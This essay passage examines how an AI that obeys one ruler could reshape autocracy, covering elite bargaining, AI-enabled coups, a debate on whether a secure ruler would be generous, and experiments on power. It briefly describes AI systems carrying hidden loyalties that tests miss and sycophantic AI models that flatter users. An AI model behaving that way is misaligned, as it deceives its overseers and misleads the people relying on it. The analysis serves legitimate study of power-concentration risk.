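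In a newer paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin add repression to their argument. A ruler who represses opponents is less likely to face a challenge soon, but if he loses one, the winner is more likely to execute him. Because he fears betrayal, he chooses more loyal but less competent advisers, who give him worse advice. Egorov and Sonin see Putin's decision to invade as a result of this, and note that he has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

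They also observe that a ruler who relies on what only a subordinate knows is in effect sharing power with that subordinate. An obedient superintelligence would end this sharing too, because it would be better informed than any minister and would have nothing to gain from serving someone else. The ruler might still get bad advice if he ordered the superintelligence to agree with him, but even then he would not need the minister.

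### A workforce loyal to one leader

The power-sharing bargain, the guardianship dilemma and the trade-off over advisers all arise because human helpers have interests of their own. *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could remove this constraint, because developers could make an entire AI workforce loyal to one person or a small group. It considers systems that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning. It estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of these systems by 2030. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and that mass production could bring this below $1.

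*AI-enabled coups* predicts that AI will not be blindly loyal to leaders by default. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey illegal orders from the head of state. In another, a president fills the executive branch with loyal AI despite media outcry and officials' resignations, and the judiciary allows it under pressure. An autocrat would probably meet less resistance and might write personal obedience into the contract. A developer could also build in a hidden loyalty to somebody else, which tests might fail to detect.

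A ruler could become safer by replacing only part of the army with robots. *AI-enabled coups* notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few robot battalions around the palace might protect a ruler in the same way, if the human army waited to see who won.

How these effects would combine is uncertain. Félix, Duarte and colleagues write in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that there is still no comprehensive theory of AI and the survival of autocrats, and they are trying to build one.

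### While people still hold the posts

For some time after the superintelligence was built, people would still run the security services, data centres and factories. An interior minister could refuse to hand over police files, a general could keep human crews in the tanks, and an industrialist could delay delivery of the robots. If they acted together, they could demand a permanent share of control before allowing further automation. They would have to make this demand early, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power in a world of advanced AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply.

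But each of them might gain by helping to automate the others. Suppose the army chief and the police chief each have an income of 10. If only the police are automated, the army chief takes over part of the police budget and gets 14, while the police chief gets 2. The reverse holds if only the army is automated. If both forces are automated, each chief gets 4. The army chief therefore gains by helping to automate the police whether or not his own force is automated. He gets 14 instead of 10 if it isn't, and 4 instead of 2 if it is. The same is true for the police chief, so both forces are automated and each chief gets 4 instead of the 10 he started with.

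Colleagues who deal with each other for years can often escape this trap, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. Full automation would weaken that restraint, since neither chief could punish anyone afterwards. The ruler could also tell each chief privately that his own post was safe. Automation might come in small steps, first payroll, then transport, then guard duty, so that nobody could tell which step was the last chance to refuse effectively. A general who did see the danger would have to sound out other officers even though a machine could read their messages.

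Still, the elite would have some power, and the third row of the table suggests that a ruler who moved against them too openly could provoke the coup he was trying to prevent. Much would depend on whether he could find other people to help him.

### Kaire's new elite

José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, thinks AI may supply such people. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, a July 2026 interview, he starts from his research on what happens when dictators open up their economies. Free markets create newly rich people who might displace the old elite. A ruler who needs the old elite reassures it by cracking down on the opposition. Kaire says Mexico's presidents did this to compensate party insiders for reforms that threatened their influence. About half of all autocracies became more abusive after liberalising.

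AI could create new wealth and influence in the same way, and Kaire regards China as the most relevant case. Xi Jinping has tightened central control over the AI sector, and one of his closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the sector. The state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. If people in this sector owe their success to the leader, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom to act against established elites.

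Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this goes. His evidence concerns who supervises the industry and which firms the state favours, and it does not show that AI executives have displaced any party official or general. But the mechanism is plausible, and a superintelligence would make it more important, because an AI company's owner who depends on the ruler could supply the machines that the old elite would rather delay.

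This change could harm the population. If the generals were still strong enough to object, a ruler might win their consent to the first robots by jailing the opposition figures the generals feared most, much as the dictators Kaire describes did to get reforms through. The new elite would have little reason to protest. Its position would be no more secure than the generals', because the ruler would need AI executives only until the AI could run the companies.

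### Engineers as guardians

Engineers would have to train the superintelligence, maintain it and assure the ruler that it obeys. They would resemble the generals in the guardianship dilemma, since they would control a powerful force and know more about it than the ruler. If he could not check their work, he would have to trust what they told him. Egorov and Sonin's reasoning suggests he might choose loyal engineers over good ones, which would be dangerous because a mistake could leave him with a machine that did not obey. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him, and a chief engineer would be in a good position to do so.

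Engineers are weaker than generals in that they have no troops who would follow them in a revolt. A ruler could also divide the engineers' work between teams that inspect each other. Above all, the engineers' jobs may be temporary. *AI-enabled coups* expects AI to take over AI research, which might leave only a few senior people with access to the most powerful systems. Once the ruler had one system he could be sure obeyed him, he could use it to check all the others, and the engineers would lose the advantage of knowing more than he does.

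Their power would therefore be greatest before that first reliable check. They might use it to ask for money, safety rules or a say in government, or to replace the ruler.

### What the elite could be left with

After automation, the elite keeps only what the ruler chooses to give. The worst possibility is a purge. Sudduth's model suggests that a perfectly safe ruler would not carry one out, but no ruler is likely to feel perfectly safe, and former insiders know where the data centres are and who guards them. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who negotiated their place from a position of strength and have valuable connections. The people who helped a ruler take control of a superintelligence would fit that description well.

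Other members of the elite currently limit how far a purge can go. Saudi Arabia arrested the former crown prince Mohammed bin Nayef in March 2020 and charged him with treason. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* explains that this cleared the way for Mohammed bin Salman without provoking other members of the royal family, whereas an execution could have endangered the succession. A ruler with an obedient army would have less reason to hold back. Some rulers have purged even people they needed, as Stalin did with his officer corps while he still depended on an army.

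A pension would be a much milder outcome and would cost the ruler little. Paying 10,000 families $10 million a year each would cost $100 billion, or 1% of a $10 trillion budget, and a superintelligent economy might well produce a budget at least that large. The ruler might think the pensions worth paying to avoid trouble with old colleagues. But the colleagues could not enforce the arrangement, and a quarrel or a change of mood could end it.

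Some members of the elite might stay on as courtiers. A ruler may want admirers, dinner guests or people who remember the early days, even if the superintelligence gives better advice. A courtier with influence over the ruler could do real good, for instance by getting a clinic built in his home province. But courtiers could offer only their company, and the ruler could replace any of them with someone whose company he enjoyed more.

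### Joint control and succession

The elite does best if its members share control of the superintelligence before they lose their other powers. If a junta of seven set it up to act only on orders signed by several members, they would rule together, and no single member could force another into retirement.

If any four of the junta's seven members can give orders, they can strip the other three of their keys. If all seven must sign every order, nobody can be excluded, but one member's refusal or death can paralyse the state. The junta might require four signatures for daily business and all seven for any change to the list of keyholders, with an agreed way to replace members who die.

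An obedient superintelligence might hold members of the elite to a power-sharing bargain, as the threat of a coup does now. If it refused every order with too few signatures, no member would need troops to protect his share. The bargain could then survive even if members could no longer rebel, a case in which Boix and Svolik's result would seem to rule it out because members would have no means of holding each other to it. Power-sharing could even be more secure than it has been in any past autocracy, which is a serious reason to doubt that control must end up with one person.

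A single member might still be able to subvert this arrangement. He might alter the machine if he controlled the building, or force the others to sign if he had armed men. A chairman might outmanoeuvre his colleagues without force if he alone could ask the machine for political advice. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup and that governments should buy such systems from several suppliers. It addresses these proposals to democracies, but members of a junta would have selfish reasons to adopt them as long as none of them knew who would otherwise prevail.

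The death of a dominant leader has sometimes given an elite its power back. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* describes research by Leber and colleagues on China's three leadership transitions after Mao. They argue that an "old guard" of senior figures with experience and their own loyal networks can restore power-sharing after such a leader dies, if its members trust each other enough to coordinate.

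Pensioners and courtiers would have no networks to use, since machines would run the army and the ministries. If the superintelligence passed to an heir, the heir would need them no more than the old ruler did. Today an autocrat who names an heir also creates a rival, because ambitious people gather around the next leader. A ruler could avoid this by ordering the superintelligence to keep the heir's name secret and to obey the heir only after the ruler's death. He might also name no heir and leave it instructions instead. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future, in which case the ruler's death would give the people around him no chance to gain power.

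## Whether a ruler with nothing to fear would be generous

If neither the elite nor the population has any leverage, what happens to them depends on what the ruler wants. Political economy gives little guidance, because its models assume that rulers act to stay in power. The question is then about human nature, and the fullest attempt to answer it is a 2026 written debate between Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, revising them in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published.

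Both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagree about how bad it would be for a single ruler or a few to control an obedient superintelligence.

### Herd's case for the secure ruler

Herd starts from the claim that most people, despite their grudges, have more goodwill than ill will toward others. He thinks this is true of most powerful people too, and that their temperament is only modestly worse than average. They usually care for their children and pets, many try to do charitable work, and few torment anyone for pleasure.

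Herd argues that rulers have done so much harm for practical reasons. They wanted labour or land, as Russian nobles wanted the labour of their serfs, and they feared that whoever overthrew them would torture them and their families. He thinks an obedient superintelligence would remove both motives. Herd accepts that power has usually corrupted people, but he blames the dangerous competition that has always come with it. He thinks secure power would make a mostly decent person better.

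He also believes that bad information and incompetence killed far more people under dictatorships than malice did, often because officials told the leader what he wanted to hear. A superintelligence could warn a ruler that the harvest was failing before anyone starved.

The last step in Herd's argument is to imagine a ruler who has decades or centuries to reflect. He would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask the machine whether they had a point. To get a flattering answer he would have to order one, and he would remember giving the order, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it. Most people would also rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. Herd expects the typical ruler to eventually leave other people free and prosperous while keeping vast resources for his own projects, though the early years might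 be bad.

Herd guesses, without data, that the chance of a very bad outcome is 1 to 10%, and he says his uncertainty is large. His estimate is for the people he thinks most likely to gain control of advanced AI. He expects that to be the sitting American president, so we can't assume the estimate applies to a general who took office in a coup. The remaining 90% or more includes outcomes that fall short of freedom and prosperity. For example, Herd counts a future locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy.

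### cousin_it's case against him

cousin_it trusts history more than Herd does. Larger gaps in power have usually meant worse treatment, he argues, even under the same ruler, since King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. If the gap itself causes the abuse, a superintelligence would make matters worse, because it would widen the gap beyond anything a ruler has had before. Herd replies that Leopold was after rubber, which a ruler with machines would not need to extort from anyone.

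A more original part of cousin_it's case is that a ruler rich enough to easily support whatever creatures he likes best might not choose existing people. He could create more agreeable ones, or keep the subjects he likes and discard the rest. Herd's premise only partly answers this. A ruler with even slight concern for the people already alive would not discard them, but he might well decide who came after them.

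A well-meaning ruler could be dangerous too. One with strong religious or political convictions might put gay people through conversion therapy or try to produce a "New Soviet Man". A superintelligence would make such projects far more likely to succeed than in the past.

Another of Herd's critics argued that the balance between a person's empathy and sadism matters less than whom he includes in his moral circle, since people can be warm to those inside it and cruel to those outside. This is a serious gap in Herd's case. An autocrat who has spent years jailing opponents has many enemies, and becoming rich and safe would not necessarily make him forgive them. In a country of 100 million, a ruler could give 95 million people excellent lives and persecute the other 5 million, and still wish people well on balance.

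### The arithmetic of cheap generosity

Herd's claim that kindness would cost the ruler almost nothing is easy to check. Suppose the superintelligence makes the economy 1,000 times as large as today's while the population stays the same. If the ruler gives away 1% of output, the people receive ten times what the country now produces, and a gift of 0.1% would equal today's whole output. In a country that now produces $10,000 a head, these gifts would be worth $100,000 and $10,000 a year to each person.

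The blogger Scott Alexander takes this reasoning to a humorous extreme in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He writes that even if a few AI owners captured everything, other people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. At worst, the reader would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The joke depends on Amodei's pledge, and people in an autocracy would need a similar pledge from their own ruler.

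In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse examine an argument that a ruler would give away more than a tiny share of his fortune. According to the argument, people tire of luxuries sooner than of doing good, so someone with even a weak wish to help others should give away most of a large enough fortune.

For example, suppose one unit is today's output, and the ruler always values giving away another unit at 0.02. If he already has c units for himself, one more is worth 1/c to him. When he has 10 units, another is worth 0.1, five times as much as giving it away, so he keeps everything. At 50 units, keeping and giving are worth the same, so a ruler with 1,000 units keeps 50 and gives away 950. But if another unit for himself were always worth 1, he would never give anything away.

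| Output (today = 1) | Given away if the ruler's own wants taper off | Given away if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse find the argument weak because some selfish wants may never diminish. A ruler might want ever more shrines to himself, or more monuments than a rival has. They point out that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without shrinking it, yet give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount. This suggests that greater wealth might not make people much more generous.

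For the population, though, 6% of the enlarged economy would be plenty, since it would be 60 times today's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most of the universe's resources would go to good uses, which is a much harder test than whether a villager gets a house and a doctor. The comparison with billionaires may still overstate how generous an autocrat would be, because billionaires live under laws they did not write and among people whose good opinion they may need.

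Multiplying wealth does nothing for people whose share is zero, and it lets a ruler spend far more on cruelty. If he spent 0.1% of the enlarged economy on tormenting his enemies, he would be spending the equivalent of today's entire output. Even a small amount of hatred could therefore cause a great deal of suffering, so Herd's argument depends on the ruler's goodwill towards each group of subjects.

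### When rivals burn the surplus

An autocrat with no rivals at home may still face other rulers with their own superintelligences. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that such rivalry would discourage generosity. cousin_it goes further, arguing that the rivalry could use up any surplus, however large, and that the rulers who care least about ordinary people would probably win.

How much would generosity slow a ruler in such a race? Suppose machines do all the work and every unit of output a ruler reinvests adds one unit to the next year's output. A ruler who reinvests everything doubles his economy each year, making it about 1,000 times larger in ten years. Suppose also that the people now live on 60% of today's output.

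| What the ruler gives the people | Output after ten years | Share of the output of a rival who gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 100% |
| 1% of output each year | 974 | 95% |
| Today's living standard, 0.6 units a year | 410 | 40% |

Giving the people 1% of output a year would take very little from the ruler, but it would be a disaster for them at first. They would get a hundredth of today's output in the first year and would need about six years to regain their present living standard. A ruler who protected that standard from the start would end up with an economy less than half the size of his rival's. Rivalry is therefore most dangerous to the population early on, when supporting people takes a large share of a small economy. Once the economy is 1,000 times larger, the same living standard takes 0.06% of output, and even a hard-pressed ruler could spare that much unless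 the contest was extremely close.

Rivals might also agree to stop racing. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two kinds of competition that people often confuse. In an ordinary arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals and could gain from an agreement, which better technology might make easier to enforce. But no such agreement is possible with a rival who wants only to grow and consume resources, because that rival does not see the race as wasteful. Few autocrats are that single-minded, but one who loved power for its own sake would come close.

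A kind ruler could also copy a ruthless one until the contest was over, then use what they had won to help people. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, partly because those with good values may have frail human beings to protect in the meantime, as the ruler in the table's last row does.

Herd expects intense competition to be brief, since rulers cannot keep building weapons forever without using them, and thinks one side will probably win outright. The main exception he allows is that the United States and China might advance side by side because each fears the other's nuclear weapons. cousin_it thinks "post-scarcity" is the wrong idea, because rivals will take over any ruler who refuses to spend resources on competition.

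Even if generosity would take only a small share of a ruler's wealth, he would therefore be generous only if he cared at least a little about his people and could spend on them without losing to a rival. cousin_it's objection about rivalry applies only if several rulers are so evenly matched that spending on people could decide the contest, and they can neither defeat one another nor make a lasting agreement. If one ruler controlled the only superintelligence, that objection would fail, though cousin_it's other objections would remain.

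Herd concludes from this that it would be safer for one person to control a superintelligence than for many people to have AI that could invent new weapons, since any of them might use it. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with the weapons and would rather spread AI widely. A reader could agree with Herd that control by one person would be safer and still expect that ruler to treat people badly.

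### What kind of person ends up in charge

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, argues that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to use AI to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). This is a reason to expect such a ruler to be less generous than the average person.

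This selection can have a large effect. Suppose one person in 100 is dangerously cruel. If cruel people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top, they will make up about 9% of rulers. If they are 50 times as likely, they will make up about a third. Herd puts such people at under 1% of humanity and accepts that they are overrepresented in positions of power. His upper figure of 10% would be right if they made up 1% of people and were 11 times as likely as everyone else to gain control. Nobody has measured that multiple for a contest over superintelligence.

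Davidson concedes to Herd's side that people with dark triad traits often hurt others for gain, and that someone who already led the world amid great abundance would have less to gain that way. Such a person might behave better once power was secure. But sadism and the wish for revenge do not depend on gain, and Davidson regards them as a greater danger from human rulers than from an AI that had seized power for itself.

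Davidson's argument concerns people who seize power with AI, and it applies less well to a ruler already in office when the technology arrives. He thinks that whether people seize power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their long-term goals are. A king who inherited his throne has not shown that he would overthrow a government to get one, because he has not yet had to make that choice.

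But most autocrats have already been through some selection. A coup leader fits Davidson's description closely. A party leader has usually spent decades defeating colleagues, which may reward ruthlessness, though Herd notes that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. The arrival of a superintelligence would then set off another contest, because the ruler's security chief or brother might take it from him. A mild king who left it to his ministers could lose it to the one who wanted it most. The selection argument is therefore weakest for a hereditary ruler who firmly controls his court, but it regains much of its strength if anyone can take the superintelligence from him.

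### The flattering adviser

Herd's ruler improves because he gets honest advice. Human advisers often fail to give it, and Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gives one reason, which is that employees whose bosses judge their work subjectively have an incentive to conform to the boss's opinion. Suppose a ruler asks a minister to estimate the harvest and can check the answer only against his own rough guess. A careful estimate will usually be closer to the truth, and so to the ruler's guess, than a careless one. The ruler therefore rewards answers close to his own, and the minister learns to report what the ruler already believes.

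Fear makes this worse because it leads rulers to choose the loyal but less competent advisers that Egorov and Sonin describe. Both explanations support Herd, because a secure ruler has less reason to prefer such advisers, and a machine that works hard without pay can do so without any guesswork about what will earn a reward.

But rulers also get flattery because they like it. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) argues that high-status chief executives attract flattery from managers and directors, which makes them overconfident in their judgement. The historian Ruth Ben-Ghiat, writing in The New York Times (2026), describes autocrats who surround themselves with admirers, cut themselves off from expert advice and start to believe their own publicity. cousin_it expects such rulers to demand a yes-man AI, and cites the American government's insistence that Anthropic's models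 place no restrictions on the government.

Herd has a good reply on questions of fact. A machine that could not tell truth from flattery would be a poor strategist, so a superintelligence would at least know when it was flattering the ruler. But he could still order it to flatter him, and Herd concedes that people tend to avoid those who ask them painful questions.

Research on current AI models gives some evidence of how flattery affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either an AI that flattered them or one that didn't. Those who got the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair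 the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Their AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. When the researchers made the AI more flattering, this benefit shrank, and users found the AI less useful and enjoyable.

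Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with an unflattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with none. A flattering adviser can therefore be worse than an honest one and still better than nothing. The subject of the advice may also matter. A ruler asking how much grain is in the stores resembles someone doing a forecasting task, but a ruler asking whether he was right to imprison a critic is more like someone describing a quarrel. The same ruler might know exactly how much grain he has and still feel sure he was right to imprison the critic.

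Even honest advice might not change what the ruler wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. They compare this to buying a partner a birthday present. Years of moral reflection might persuade someone that the money should go to strangers, but few people would skip the present for that reason. A ruler might likewise keep power while accepting that a wiser version of himself would give it up.

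Herd would answer that the ruler has centuries in which to become generous. One reader of the debate took him to mean that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking the machine to help him become a better person, and would almost certainly do so over centuries. But he might first ask for something else, such as never to doubt his religion again. If that request is three times as likely on any given day, and whichever request he makes first permanently rules out the other, his chance of ever asking to become better is only one in four, however long he lives. A long life helps only if rulers are more likely to choose lasting changes for the better than for the worse.

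### Whether kindness is enough

Even if Herd is right and the ruler is generous for life, the philosopher Philip Pettit would deny that the ruler's subjects were free. For Pettit, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful person can do it as he pleases and nothing forces him to consider the interests of the people affected. To be free is to live without such a master, which philosophers call freedom as non-domination.

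In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applied the idea to a superintelligence that rules people kindly and takes orders from no one. He compared its subjects to pets, who may roam the house only as long as their owner allows it. Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so his argument applies equally when the machine obeys a human ruler, who then takes the place of the pet owner.

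Under the more familiar idea of negative liberty, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. A farmer whose ruler never interferes with him is free in this sense, but in Pettit's sense he is unfree as long as the ruler could take the farm at any time. Pettit's suggested test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The farmer would probably fail it, because he would watch his words when the ruler visited.

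Pettit accepts some uses of power. A tax, for example, restricts what people can do, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge it and the government has to answer. Sparrow adds that the final check on any government is the people's ability to overthrow it. Autocracies already dominate their subjects in Pettit's sense, but the subjects keep some of that ability, which a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and enough robots would take away.

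The ruler could try to free his subjects by ordering the machine never to harm them and to ignore any later order to do so. They would then no longer depend on his mood. But someone has to decide what counts as harm, and if the subjects could not challenge the machine's interpretation, they would still live under a power they could not contest. To free them in Pettit's sense, the ruler would have to give them some control over the machine. Herd thinks a ruler is unlikely to bind himself even to a fixed set of values, because he would lose his own freedom.

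Welfarists, who judge a political order by how well people's lives go, can reply that Sparrow asks too much. A mother in a poor republic may have no reason to fear any official and still lose a child to a disease that the generous ruler's hospitals would cure. Sparrow says that living at someone's mercy is frightening and makes it hard to plan, but a welfarist can count those harms too and may find that the benefits of the hospitals outweigh them. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to accept such a bargain, though he insists that they should see it as a threat.

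A welfarist also has practical reasons to want protection from the ruler's will. If each ruler in a line of 20 had a 5% chance of turning cruel, the chance that all 20 stayed kind would be only 36%. Over a long period, the two views would therefore often recommend the same safeguards.

Welfarism and Pettit's account differ when good treatment is certain, perhaps most sharply over cousin_it's suggestion that a ruler might remake his subjects. Suppose he altered them until they loved him and wanted only what they had. A welfarist who measures welfare by contentment would have to call this a success, while one who includes autonomy could object. Under Pettit's account, it is wrong however welfare is measured, because the ruler decided what his subjects would want and they had no power to refuse.

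## What experiments and surveys show about people with power

Herd expects secure power to make a mostly decent person better. History is a poor test of this, because people who gained power may have been unusual before they had it. In an experiment, researchers can assign power at random and see whether it changes how people behave. They can't give participants a superintelligence, but they can vary two things it would give a ruler: more control over other people and less risk of losing that control.

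### Taking more from followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students real power over money. Their first experiment involved 478 business students at a Swiss university and made 162 of them leaders by lot. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also choose to take 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180.

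Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of enriching themselves at the follower's expense, compared with 78% for leaders with three followers and four options.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the game with the same points, paid in euros, and analysed the choices of 149 student leaders. They confirmed only half of the original result.

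| Leader's position | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the first. One possible reason is that leaders in the repeat worked through three moral dilemmas before they chose, which may have made them think harder about fairness. Even the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are. That would not help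 most of an autocrat's subjects, since he will never meet them.

The fourth option also paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish choice, so these leaders may just have faced a bigger temptation. Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a model that allows for this. A leader gains *l* from each extra unit taken and feels discomfort *c* for each unit beyond what people consider fair. The leader keeps taking as long as *l* is greater than *c*. The model assumes that power reduces *c*.

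Suppose *l* is 1 and *c* is 1.2, so that the leader stops at the fair amount. If power lowers *c* to 0.8, the leader takes as much as possible. But a superintelligence could also lower *l* by making the ruler richer, if his wants taper off as his wealth grows. If *l* fell to 0.1, a leader with a *c* of 0.8 would stop at the fair amount again. In this model, Herd is right only about a ruler whose wants shrink faster than his scruples.

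All these leaders were secure, since no follower could punish or replace them. Many still took the money, so security alone does not make people generous. But 62% of the leaders in the repeat took nothing extra, and 57 of the 149 gave up some of their own money to help their followers. That fits Herd's view that most people have more goodwill than ill will.

### Breaking one's own rules

Bendahan and colleagues also tested whether leaders kept to standards they had set themselves. They asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. They then told everyone the result and appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. During the game, 72 of these leaders gained more power, getting two more followers after the fifth decision and a fourth option after the tenth.

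Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with growing power. Most of the change came with the fourth option. For leaders with growing power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly five times out of five rose from 20% to 25% when the followers were added, and to 39% when the fourth option was added. For leaders whose power stayed low, it remained at 13 to 15%, so more time in charge did not by itself make them more or less selfish.

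This makes it hard to judge a future ruler by what he says before he has a superintelligence. A party secretary could sincerely promise to use it for the people and still break the promise once he had choices he had never had before.

### Which people power changes

In the 15-round game, students who scored high on a personality test of honesty started out less selfish, but growing power affected them about as much as it affected other students. Testosterone made more difference. Power increased selfish choices among leaders with low levels of the hormone, but more than twice as strongly among those with high levels.

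In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reported the more hopeful finding that power's effect depends on people's moral identity, meaning how far they see being moral as part of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly, apparently because power made them more alert to the moral side of a decision.

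The two results could both hold, because DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of power, while Bendahan's team changed what leaders could do. Honesty is also a different trait from moral identity. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) notes that power gives people more freedom to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they were like to begin with. If so, Herd's prediction would hold for only some rulers. And a strong moral identity would not protect against the well-meaning zealots cousin_it fears.

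### When leaders fear losing their place

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, directly tested the effects of having a secure hold on power in five experiments. Some participants led a group and knew that nobody could replace them, while others led a group but learned that the roles might change during the session. A third set worked in groups of equals. The researchers also measured how much each person wanted admiration and how much each wanted dominance, the latter with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going".

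*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes experiments in which leaders heard that one member of their group was especially good at the coming task. In one, the group had to build a puzzle, and insecure leaders who wanted dominance tended to make the expert hold the stopwatch instead of directing the work or building the puzzle. In another, the leader had to help choose someone to send away, and these leaders preferred to lose the expert and keep a member they knew to be inept. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to themselves.

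Secure leaders did none of this, even if they wanted dominance. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration also helped their groups, whether or not their power was secure. Maner and Case therefore suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does, which is close to Herd's position.

The expert with the stopwatch is much like the able general whom an insecure ruler sidelines, so these experiments support the idea that a safe ruler has less reason to purge his elite. They are weaker evidence about how he would treat the population, because a secure leader had nothing to gain by harming the group and gave up nothing by helping it. In Bendahan's game, equally secure leaders could profit from harm, and many did. The two sets of experiments suggest that security stops people from doing harm out of fear but not for gain. Herd's argument therefore depends on the ruler's wealth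 as well as his safety.

*On keeping your enemies close*, a later paper by the same researchers, found a similar pattern. Leaders chose to stay near a threatening group member, apparently to watch that person, but only when the leaders' power was unstable and their group faced no rival. In one experiment, the researchers had told leaders that the group would do better if the leader and that member worked in separate rooms. Because these studies come from the same laboratory, their agreement is weaker support than independent confirmation would be.

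A rival group also ended the selfish behaviour in Maner and Mead's experiments. The rival made the expert's help more valuable to the leader. An autocrat whose machines did all the work would not need such help, so competition with foreign powers might not make him treat his people well.

A ruler can also feel threatened when nobody is trying to replace him. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported in 2009 that powerful people who feel incompetent become aggressive. A superintelligence might relieve a ruler's feeling of incompetence by making every project succeed, or it might worsen the feeling, since he would spend his days with an adviser that understood everything better than he did.

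Having no power at all may partly protect people. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Handgraaf and others in which more power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person had no power. This result favours Herd, and it is one of the few laboratory findings that bear directly on a population without leverage.

### From a classroom to a palace

The leaders in Bendahan's first experiment earned between $12 and $21, and those in the second earned $59 on average. Because these sums are small, the results could overstate or understate how selfishly people would act with more at stake. Some students may take a few extra dollars because the loss hardly hurts anyone, but would never take a family's home. Others may be generous because it costs them only a few dollars, and would behave differently if a fortune were at stake.

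The students also held power for minutes or hours, while Herd's claim is about decades of reflection with an honest adviser. No experiment has lasted nearly that long. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which powerful people ignored advice and were worse at seeing another person's point of view. If that held for rulers, honest advice would do less good than Herd expects. But many experiments on power only asked people to imagine or remember having it, and participants may have guessed how the researchers expected them to behave.

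These students also became leaders by chance. If Davidson is right about who wins contests for power, a random student is probably kinder than the typical autocrat. People who want dominance behaved worst when their power was insecure, and such people are probably common among autocrats. This effect would matter most in the years before the superintelligence made the ruler safe, when he would still have generals and rivals to fear.

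Even the leaders who were told their positions were secure had only a researcher's promise. The university set the rules, limited the harm participants could do, and sent everyone home afterwards. No laboratory can reproduce the position of a ruler whose machines could defeat any opponent, because nobody would have power over him.

### Support for endless punishment

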